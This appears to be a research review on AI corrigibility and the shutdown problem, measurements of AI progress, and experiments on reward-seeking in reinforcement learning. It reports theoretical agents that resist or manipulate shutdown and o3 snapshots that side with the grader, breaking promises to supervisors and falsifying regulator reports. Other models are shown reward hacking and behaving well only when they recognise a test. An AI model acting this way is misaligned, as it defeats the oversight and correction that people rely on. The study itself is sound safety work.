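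Finding the best strategies takes a great deal of computing, even in small games. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) cut the computation by an exponential factor and dropped the assumption that the human is perfectly rational. Its method could handle larger problems than earlier methods could, but these problems were still nothing like the tasks companies now give AI agents.

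### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, models deference as a single decision by a robot that is considering an action. The robot can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait, which lets the human press the off switch.

Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3.

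- Acting without asking is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 on average.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Waiting for a perfectly informed human is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, because she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad.

The robot does best by waiting, even though it thinks the action is probably fine. The general rule behind this is

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0),

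where U is the action's value to the human and E means the average over the robot's beliefs. The left side is the value of letting her choose, and the right side is the best the robot can do alone. The rule holds because max(U, 0) is never less than U and never less than 0. If the robot thinks the action could be good and could be bad, waiting is strictly better. If it is certain, waiting gains nothing.

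Real people sometimes give the wrong answer. If they do so at rate e, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth 0.7 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.3 × e × 10 = 7 − 10e. When e exceeds 0.3, this is less than 4, the value of acting without waiting. The robot's own guess is also wrong with probability 0.3. When the possible gain and loss are equal, the robot should defer only to someone who is wrong less often than it is.

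| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting alone | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Human error rate at which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 5 | 50% |
| 70% | 4 | 7 | 30% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

This is worrying, because a machine that keeps learning what people want will become more confident and have less reason to defer to them. Sometimes it shouldn't defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. But a machine that is wrongly confident will also override competent adults who try to switch it off.

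Now suppose the robot is 99% sure that an action is worth +10, but sees a 1% chance that it is worth −1,000. Acting alone is worth −0.1. Waiting for the human's decision is worth 9.9 − 19.9e, where e is the chance that the human decides wrongly, and this is positive even if the human is wrong almost half the time. So even a very confident machine can have good reason to defer to fallible people, provided it accounts for the small chance of catastrophe.

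A robot with no idea what people want is useless, so designers can't simply make it as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that uncertainty beyond what the evidence supports makes the robot more willing to wait but less valuable, and that it loses more value when it has more actions to choose from. But *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a robot dealing with a fallible human will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain about what the human wants.

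### When the reason to defer disappears

In the off-switch game, the human is the robot's only source of information. Suppose she is wrong 5% of the time, so waiting is worth 6.5, and the robot finds another source that is wrong only 2% of the time. The robot then does better to disable the switch and use that source to decide for itself, which is worth 6.8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention this limitation themselves, and *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists it among the conditions on which deference depends. The limitation matters more for a language model trained on a large share of everything people have written than it did for the robots of 2016.

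Deference can also fail when the human and the machine have different evidence. Suppose the robot has a sensor reading that makes it 95% sure the action is good. The human can't see the reading, and her evidence misleads her 10% of the time. Acting alone has an expected value of 9 and waiting for her decision has an expected value of 8.5, so the robot goes ahead without her, even though both are rational and want the same thing. If the robot could show her the reading in a form she understood, waiting would again be the better choice, but a superintelligence may often have evidence that no human could understand.

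A more basic problem is that the designers may get the machine's uncertainty wrong. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, described a case where a programmer accidentally swaps a plus and a minus sign in the formula a robot uses to value its options. The robot can take a safe option worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth +2 or −50, and only the human knows which. In 10% of cases, the robot has the faulty formula and calculates the risky option's value as +2 or +54 instead. It is correctly uncertain which of the two applies, but both exceed 1, so it takes the risky option even if the human orders it to shut down. In half of these cases, or 5% overall, she loses 50, an average loss of 2.5 across all cases. No outcome is worth more than 2, so gains in the other cases can't make up for this, and she loses on average whatever she does.

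If the robot is hard-wired to obey a shutdown command without weighing it, the game is worth 0.9. The loss returns if the robot can find a route that avoids the point where the command works. Carey concludes that safety should depend on one small, carefully verified part working correctly, rather than on the designers getting an entire set of beliefs about human values right.

The designers could also have made the robot uncertain about its formula, which would help with every error they anticipated. But people need an off switch most for the errors nobody foresaw, and Carey argues that no computer could reason over every possible formula.

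Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues had already made a similar objection in *Corrigibility* (2015). They imagine programmers who tell a machine to maximise people's inner satisfaction, and who assume they can correct it by telling it they are dissatisfied. The machine is uncertain what satisfies people, so it studies whether opiates or stimulants work better. It still resists anyone who tries to stop it from drugging people.

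Assistance games also need an accurate account of how people's behaviour relates to what they want. Russell gives the example of a chess player who makes a losing move. A machine that assumed people were perfectly rational would conclude that the player wanted to lose. People's preferences also change with experience, so a machine might gradually steer them towards wanting things that are easier to provide.

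### The shutdown problem

Other researchers leave the machine's ordinary goal unchanged and seek only a shutdown button that works. Soares and colleagues wanted the machine to shut down when somebody presses the button and otherwise pursue its goal. It must not prevent anyone from pressing the button or cause anyone to press it, and any machines it builds must obey the button too.

The obvious method is to reward the machine for shutting down when told to, but the right reward is hard to set. If the machine expects 100 points from its work and gets 50 for shutting down, it has reason to keep people from pressing its shutdown button. If it gets 150, it has reason to behave so badly that somebody presses the button. A reward of exactly 100 removes both incentives, but only until the number of points the machine expects from its work changes.

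Soares and colleagues examined a reward that adjusts itself to keep the machine indifferent to whether its button is pressed. They found that such a machine plans as if nobody will ever press the button. Suppose it gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. Just watching the toss is worth 5 points on average. But the machine can also build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the machine values this plan at 10 points and builds the arm. It also won't accept even the slightest inconvenience to make sure that the machines it builds can be shut down.

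"Corrigibility" also rejects penalties for deception and for blocking the shutdown button, because a penalty gives a clever machine a reason to look for harmful acts that the rule doesn't cover. The paper compares such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to counter the heating coil.

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) showed that the difficulty goes beyond particular reward schemes. Its first theorem says that, under some ordinary-looking conditions, an agent that prefers the button unpressed will try to prevent people from pressing it, and one that prefers it pressed will try to cause that. The second theorem implies that a useful agent will usually have such a preference. For example, an agent might be able to find between zero and five facts, and prefer more to fewer. Its life is short if the button is pressed and long if it isn't, which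 gives 36 pairs of one short life and one long life. If three facts in a short life are exactly as good as two in a long one, then four in a short life must be better than two in a long one. Each long life can therefore tie with at most one short life, which allows at most six ties. In at least 30 of the 36 pairs, then, the agent prefers one life to the other and so has a preference about the button.

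His third theorem is that an agent willing to give up something now for more later will sometimes also give up something now to influence whether the button is pressed later. The more patient the agent is, the more it will give up. Unfortunately, patience and the ability to tell better outcomes from worse ones are much of what makes an agent useful.

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that these theorems show less than they seem to, because they describe what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something it has found on a walk but drops it when told to. A request to shut down is also evidence that something may be going badly wrong, and an agent that cares at all about what people want will take it into account. Thorstad accepts that AI systems may not always do what people want, but he thinks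 this falls far short of showing that an agent would cause a catastrophe after people have emphatically told it to stop.

He makes a similar objection to a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. The theorem describes unfamiliar situations in which most of the goals that fit an agent's training would lead it to avoid being shut down, but it treats all those goals as equally likely. By that reasoning, a system that has learned not to steal garden snakes might easily steal an albino one if it had never seen one in training.

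Thorstad is right that the theorems don't establish a danger without further assumptions about what agents care about. But MIRI's researchers make such an assumption when they predict that training will produce the wrong goals. Proofs about ideal agents can't settle whether that prediction is correct, because it depends on what training produces.

### Recent work on provable corrigibility

Thornley's second theorem assumes that, for any two outcomes, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Thornley (2025) proposes dropping that assumption in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*. His agent has preferences only between lives of the same length. Given a free choice, it picks a length at random and then does as well as it can in that time. He proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent is neutral, meaning roughly that it never gives anything up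 to make an earlier or later shutdown more likely.

Carissa Cullen and colleagues tried this on four language models of modest size in *Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice* (2026). The training reward for a given shutdown time falls as a model chooses that time more often, so the models learn to vary their choices. In one test, a model writing a legal brief has a 65% chance of an early shutdown, with a brief that scores 3, and a 35% chance of a late one, with a brief that scores 9. It can cut the chance of early shutdown to 25%, but the scores then fall to 1 and 7 respectively. This raises the average score from 5.1 to 5.5, but a neutral model should refuse, because the brief would be worse at either shutdown time. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the new training reduced the share of answers that accepted lower scores to influence the timing of shutdown by 5 to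 20 percentage points. When there was little to gain from influencing it, the reduction was 17 to 27 points. The team had rerun its experiments after finding that the order of the options had partly driven some earlier results, so these figures are probably more reliable, but they come from multiple-choice questions about imaginary shutdowns.

The models scored close to the maximum for usefulness, but the study measures usefulness only against other runs of the same length. Thorstad objects that this hides how much a neutral agent gives up, since it would still choose a short run about half the time when it could collect far more by running longer. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) adds that such an agent would treat even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as guaranteed. The paper offers a method for making an AI accept updates whatever its goal, based on the AI's own predictions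 of how well it would do without the update. Unlike Russell's approach, this method doesn't need a machine that is already trying to serve people.

Other researchers give obedience strict priority. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) scores safety separately from the task, so that success at the task can't outweigh a refusal to shut down. It proves that this works exactly for a single round of the off-switch game, even when the human and the machine see different things. For many rounds, in which the machine may also create other agents, it proves only that the chance of a violation stays below a limit that depends on how accurately the machine learned each value and how well it plans. This guarantee is more realistic than the certainty Yampolskiy asks for, but it helps only if someone can measure the learning and planning errors in a real system. *Why AI Safety Requires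 Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines several of these ideas by treating the shutdown problem as a special case of the assistance game. The "non-Archimedean utilities" in its title are values that no amount of a lesser good can outweigh.

### Proving that software is safe

Formal verification suits Carey's small, verified part. It means proving mathematically that a program has some property on every input the proof covers. A simple program then checks the proof step by step, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof. In 2022, Russell described this as routine for chip designs and for software in high-stakes uses. It was also slow. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

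AI systems that write proofs could make this much faster, since the checking program would reject faulty ones. But a proof guarantees only the property it states. For example, it might show that a program can't crash with a memory error on inputs up to a certain size, but not show what happens on larger ones.

Proving something similar about a trained network is much harder. One reason is that "never manipulates its operators" has no exact definition, unlike "never reads memory it doesn't own". Another is that programmers write code in parts, each with a purpose, so a proof can go through it part by part, but training produces billions of numbers without any such plan. A common type of artificial neuron is either on or off for a given input, so 100 of them can have up to about 10<sup>30</sup> on-off patterns, and a proof about the network has to cover every pattern that can occur. Shortcuts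 exist for small networks, but frontier models are far larger.

For now, verification can do more for the software around a model than for the model itself. For example, engineers could prove that a shutdown command always reaches the machines a model runs on and stops them. That would help, because it would rule out bugs that a clever system could exploit to avoid shutdown. But the proof wouldn't cover a model that persuades its operators not to give the command, or one that has already copied itself to other machines.

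### What converting today's models would take

Developers haven't built today's frontier models on any of these designs. In 2022, Russell expected AI to move back over the following decade towards systems made of separate parts with well-defined meanings, which would suit both assistance games and proofs. So far, the leading companies have kept using large trained networks.

Existing training partly resembles an assistance game, since developers often reward a model according to people's judgements of its answers. But *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* points out that this training combines everything people care about into a single score, with no guarantee that obeying the off switch will count for more than finishing the task. The finished model also doesn't keep explicit probabilities about what its users want, which it could update as they correct it.

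Russell's very ambitious version of conversion would require researchers to remove the assumption of a known objective from search, planning, reinforcement learning and the other branches of AI, then rebuild each one. They would also have to decide how uncertain a machine should be at the start, how it should learn from people who make mistakes, and whose preferences count when people disagree. The resulting systems would have to compete with models that companies already sell.

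An easier route is to keep today's networks and train them to behave like the machines in the theory. *Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice* suggests that companies take the training tasks they already plan to use, add ways for the model to affect how long it runs, and change the reward. A company could probably try this without rebuilding anything. But the theorems apply to agents that have the right preferences, and a network might only have learned to act as if it had them in training. *The Veto Variable* takes seriously Christiano's suggestion that rewarding deference could make it a stable habit, but this would protect people only if the habit held in situations unlike the training.

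Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published the assistance game in 2016, and ten years later Russell's rebuilding has hardly begun at the frontier. If control depends on finishing it before his loss-of-control transition, the time margin is probably negative unless AI systems do much of the work or governments slow the race. If retraining existing networks is enough, the delay could be as short as one development cycle, but companies would need good evidence that the training had worked.

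## Measurements of how fast AI is advancing

How long researchers have to finish this work depends on how fast AI is improving. Outsiders have mostly had to judge the pace from test scores, which tell them little once models get nearly every question right. In November 2026, OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, a measurement that AI companies usually keep private.

### Pretraining loss

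Pretraining loss is a base model's error in predicting unseen text. Researchers calculate it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the example "I really like chocolate". Given "I really like", the model assigns a probability to "chocolate" as the next token. Researchers take the negative natural logarithm of that probability, which is 0.11 for a probability of 90%, 0.69 for 50%, and 4.6 for 1%. They do the same for every other token and average the results.

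Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks log-perplexity is the best guide to where AI is going. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most other AI techniques only harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on huge amounts of text. He wants companies to base common safety limits on the measure. His figures cover models from GPT-3.5 onwards, tested on code from OpenAI's codebase. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at about 0.68 to 0.70.

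Small differences between these numbers compound with every token. Over a 100-token passage, a model at 0.76 typically gives the real text a probability about ten billion times higher than a model at 0.99 does.

OpenAI gave figures for 13 models. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, left out an unreleased internal model and fitted two straight lines to the rest. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. The table shows how long the next step would take at different speeds.

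| Pace | Fall per year | From 0.76 to 0.70 | From 0.76 to 0.68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 to early 2026 | 0.022 | 2.7 years | 3.6 years |
| Rough average, 2022 to late 2026 | 0.058 | 1.0 years | 1.4 years |
| Since February 2026 | 0.156 | 4.6 months | 6.2 months |

OpenAI already had a model at 0.76 when it published the figures, so some of that time has presumably gone.

### Is the sevenfold acceleration real?

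The slow line poorly describes what happened before 2026. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 by 0.08, about as much as the line falls over the entire period. OpenAI's pretraining then mostly stalled. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4 had almost three years earlier. So METR's factor of seven compares a burst of progress with an average that includes a long stall.

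In *gw's Shortform*, the forum commenter gw (2026) thinks the stall explains the burst. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and a new base model around March 2026 let it benefit from two years of research at once. The company also had spare computing power to scale up further. gw calls this the hypothesis to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out. If it is right, the backlog will run out and the curve will flatten, so the middle row of the table is probably a better guide than the last. If AI systems are now producing the improvements themselves, the curve should stay steep or get steeper. Nine months of data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, but another year of data probably would be.

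The measurements may also be unreliable. OpenAI tested its models on a small amount of text, and Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if the results weren't corrected for this change, they could hide real progress and exaggerate the stall. And since the test text is code, a company could lower its score by training on more code, without making the model better at everything else.

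METR is also cautious because two indexes that combine many test results, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and one called MCI, show no break in trend to match the one in the loss data. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they benefit from writing many tokens before they answer. Loss would not capture this difference because it measures one prediction at a time.

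Pretraining loss also doesn't measure anything a model learns after pretraining. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in December, and it also falls over time. But *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

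Ivanov measured this effect in models that anyone can download in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. Among models with equally good pretraining, ECI scores rose 52% as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov isn't sure that the result carries over to the leading companies' models. If it does, stalled pretraining would slow AI progress by roughly half, and a sevenfold speed-up in pretraining would speed up AI progress overall by much less than seven times.

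### The length of task that models can complete

METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a task takes people when an AI model has a 50% chance of completing it. To estimate it, METR times people on a large set of software tasks and then gives AI models the same tasks. A five-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for five hours, or that it can do everything a person does in an afternoon.

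In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, describes how quickly AI progress outpaced her forecast. In January, the record time horizon was about five hours, set by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and she guessed that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours. Taken literally, that is a doubling every two months.

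Cotra does not take METR's estimate literally. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 hours to 66 hours, so the data fit anything from almost no improvement to a thirteenfold one. METR had few very long tasks and had often estimated, rather than measured, how long those take humans. The best models were also already completing nearly all the tasks in the set.

METR's November 2026 update tried to address the difficulty of measuring AI capabilities by using much longer and more open-ended tasks. The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) gives the earlier trend as a doubling every four months and reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

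METR's estimate of how fast time horizons grow is more robust than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with allowance for errors in the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts as well would raise them by 28% to 47%. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its most skilled people, its recorded times for those tasks are too short, and this untested bias could change the doubling time too.

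*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examines 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and identifies a different weakness. Tasks that take people two minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks that take them 30. Some of the early growth in time horizons therefore took less improvement in AI than later growth did. Going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This matters less for current models, because Fithian found that beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time.

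The most damaging criticism of METR's chart comes from *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), which compared extrapolations of the chart with OpenAI's and Google's internal figures on the tasks their own staff give to AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Real work is messier than a benchmark, where somebody has already defined the task and a way to check the answer.

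A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If horizons keep doubling every four months and the gap between the benchmark and real work stays constant, real work lags by about 20 months. Naam doesn't think the gap is constant, though. OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, METR's chart will become less useful for predicting when AI could act effectively in the world.

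### AI systems doing AI research

The pace of AI progress could change if AI systems do more of the research. OpenAI published unusually detailed figures on this in September 2026. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. The ratio had been below one before June, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

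OpenAI counted how long its agents ran, not what they achieved, although Kahn describes this as more than three days of research output for each human day. An agent-workday is eight hours, so 3.1 of them come to about 25 hours, or roughly one agent running day and night for each day a researcher works. Usage varied widely around this average, with the median researcher spending over $600 a day on running agents and those at the 90th percentile spending over $7,000.

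OpenAI's other figures show that the agents still depended on people. Agents needed at least one human intervention in more than half of the successful tasks that took them four to eight hours, and high-level planning made up very little of the work researchers gave them. OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under direction. It aims to have a full automated researcher by March 2028.

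The best evidence of AI's effect on the rate of progress comes from Anthropic, which let METR study its internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was advancing roughly twice as fast as before, though it wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to three times. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) add in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR attributed perhaps 80% of this acceleration to AI. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is 2<sup>0.8</sup>, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast.

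Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The estimate is still informative, because the people who made it saw data that nobody else outside the company has seen. The estimate also surprised people who already expected fast progress. Lifland and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, had published forecasts less than three months earlier, and even the most aggressive of them gave less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November.

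Such a surprise could mean that the forecasting model was wrong or that METR's estimate is too high. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a comment thread that is still active, offers an explanation that doesn't involve AI systems helping with research. OpenAI's rate of progress on the ECI roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models that reason at length before answering. Anthropic's rate increased by a similar amount in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic just got the same one-off benefit from reinforcement learning later.

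Epoch AI, the research group behind the ECI, found that progress accelerated on three of the four measures it studied around the time reasoning models arrived. Progress did not accelerate on the fourth, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, possibly because companies had not aimed their reinforcement learning at that kind of test.

Public data alone can't rule out nostalgebraist's explanation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump and no change in the underlying rate, but he thinks the companies' unreleased models make that view untenable. Future data should also help, since Anthropic's new rate would stay constant after a one-off benefit but should keep rising if AI is driving the research.

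### How fast recursive self-improvement could run

If AI progress doubled in speed and stayed at that pace, a loss of control that had been ten years away would be five years away. Recursive self-improvement could shorten this further, because each generation of AI would speed up work on the next. If the pace started at twice the old rate and then doubled every year, the same ten years of progress would take just over two years.

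Whether anything like this can happen depends largely on diminishing returns to research effort. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, considers a world where AI has taken over the research and the supply of chips is fixed, so progress must come from better software. He uses *r* for the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If *r* is 2, doubling the effort quadruples efficiency.

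More efficient software lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips. Suppose that doubling the efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers. The next doubling needs 2<sup>1/*r*</sup> times as much research as the last one, but twice as many researchers are working on it. Each doubling therefore takes 2<sup>1/*r*</sup>/2 times as long as the one before. If the first takes six months, small differences in *r* have huge effects:

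| Value of *r* | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings, about a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 20 months |
| 1 | Equally long | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 27 years |

If *r* is 2, the tenth doubling takes about eight days, which is too little time for anyone to test a safety method properly between generations. If *r* is 0.7, self-improvement slows and eventually stalls.

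*r* is hard to measure. Researchers usually estimate it by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. But some innovations help large training runs much more than small ones, and companies keep making their runs larger. Part of the measured gain therefore comes from extra computing power, which would not be available if the supply of chips were fixed.

Davidson thinks the correction is small. In his made-up example, a year's improvement in software looks like a 3.3-fold gain when a company measures it on the new, larger training run, but a 2.5-fold gain on a run of the old size. Using the smaller figure reduces the growth rate, and so *r*, by about a quarter. This makes little difference if *r* is 2, but it would lower an *r* of 1.2 to about 0.9, which is too low for an explosion. Davidson asks companies to publish the data that would settle the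 question.

The calculation also assumes that extra AI researchers are always useful, but they may not be, because they need chips to run experiments. Suppose experiments take up half of a research project's time and AI can't shorten them. If AI does everything else ten times faster, the project goes only 1.8 times faster. Even if that other work took no time, the project would only go twice as fast. This is one reason Lifland and colleagues say that speeding up overall progress by 1.7 times is a much bigger deal than making employees 1.7 times as productive. In this example, everything other than the experiments would have to go almost six times faster to speed up the project by 1.7 times.

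Experiments could become less of an obstacle, however, because more efficient software reduces the computing power each one needs, and researchers with better judgement run fewer useless ones. Judgement may therefore be the most important bottleneck, and AI is still weak at it. In METR's November tests, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer immediately, but nobody can immediately check whether a new research direction was a good choice.

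The need for better data may also limit how fast AI advances. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of methods and public datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025. Improved data made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for improved model design. AI agents can filter existing text and write more of it, but they may not be able to replace new information from the world as easily. Patel and Han's experiments were very small by industry standards, so they are weak evidence of how frontier models will improve.

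METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted that part of the analysis. Fast recursive self-improvement is therefore a serious possibility, but there is too little public evidence to say how likely it is.

### The missing half of the margin

None of these series measures how close AI is to escaping human control. That depends on what a system could do while people tried to stop it, whether it would try to escape, and how much access people had given it. Pretraining loss on OpenAI's code measures none of these. Even Pachocki's window of 0.68 to 0.70 is an educated guess about capabilities, and Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. These charts might entirely miss the slow loss of control through dependence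 that Joy worried about.

Nobody publishes a comparable series of measurements for alignment. Loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts the next token in a text, is easy to calculate because the actual next token is known. Researchers have no known answer to check a model's intentions against, and a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. This is a problem for Pachocki's proposed limits. As Kaplan describes them, companies would not cross a given level of loss until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a certain milestone, so they would have to measure that ability too. Lorica thinks progress in monitoring deserves at least as much attention as the usual measures of performance.

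## Experiments on whether alignment methods keep up

Researchers can change one thing about how a model is trained and see whether it behaves better or worse, but nobody can chart progress in alignment the way METR charts task lengths. These experiments are relevant to the second half of the time margin, the time until somebody solves the control problem.

*An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) distinguishes goal alignment from value alignment, which makes the results easier to interpret. A goal-aligned model tries to do the task people set it, including working out what they meant. A value-aligned model holds to broad principles, such as honesty and concern for people, even when its instructions conflict or it faces a situation unlike anything in its training. Pachocki concedes that the boundary is blurry, but when he talks about the long-term importance of alignment, he means value alignment.

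Customers notice quickly if a model doesn't do what they asked, so companies have a commercial reason to improve goal alignment. Value alignment is much harder to test. Pachocki wants models to keep human values whether or not they believe people are supervising them, but a model may treat any test as supervision.

### Models that side with the grader

In reinforcement learning, a program called a grader scores what the model does. A model can earn high scores because it is trying to do what its developers want, or because it is trying to do whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, both motives produce the same behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated these motives by changing what models believed about the grader. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that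 such beliefs guide its behaviour. The team came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models.

The team had an AI model write thousands of fake memos, news stories and style guides. They fine-tuned one copy of the model being tested on documents in which the grader liked one thing and OpenAI's leadership liked the opposite, and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If each copy leans towards what the grader likes in its own documents, the model is following the grader's preferences rather than the leadership's. Telling the model in a prompt what the grader likes would not have worked well, because a capable model may suspect a test and choose whatever it thinks the tester wants.

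Most of the preferences were trivial, such as single or double quotation marks in code, so that the model would have no other reason to care about them. The team first tried the method on three models it had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. The method identified the right target in most comparisons, although the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests.

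They then tested four snapshots of OpenAI's o3, all from a single training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later snapshots generally sided with the grader more strongly, whether the documents set it against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. The results changed much less from snapshot to snapshot when the documents set two of the other authorities against each other, so the later snapshots probably hadn't just become more obedient to authority in general.

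The trend also appeared in behavior more important than punctuation. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could then complete its task only by breaking the promise. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who insist on honesty, or the reverse.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
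|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The snapshot from later in training was more honest than the earlier one when it believed honesty would be rewarded, and far less honest when it believed the opposite. A company that tested both snapshots only under a grader known to reward honesty would conclude that training had improved the model. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify reports to a regulator, showed a similar pattern.

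These snapshots lacked the safety training that released models get, so the experiment shows what reinforcement learning can do when nothing counteracts it, not how a released model behaves. The increase was also smaller and less certain on two of the four main coding tests, and the team doesn't know why.

At least one attempt to find the effect in another model has failed. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tested Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published snapshots from before and after reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 probably had far less reinforcement learning than o3 and may never have formed much of an idea of a grader. If so, this result is only mildly reassuring about stronger models, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't turn every model into a reward-seeker.

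The effect also varies widely between models that have learned to cheat. Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained versions of two open models to reward-hack. On one question of coding style, Højmark and colleagues found that this training raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* found that models trained on four games often learned to exploit loopholes that nobody had pointed out to them.

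### Why reward-seeking spreads

Reinforcement learning acts on a model's habits somewhat as natural selection acts on genes. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows an equation from population genetics to predict which habits will grow. It uses the log-odds of a behaviour, L = ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is how often the model behaves that way. In simplified form, each batch of training changes L by

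ΔL = k × g,

where g is how far the behaviour outscores the alternatives, in standard deviations, and k is a constant for the training method.

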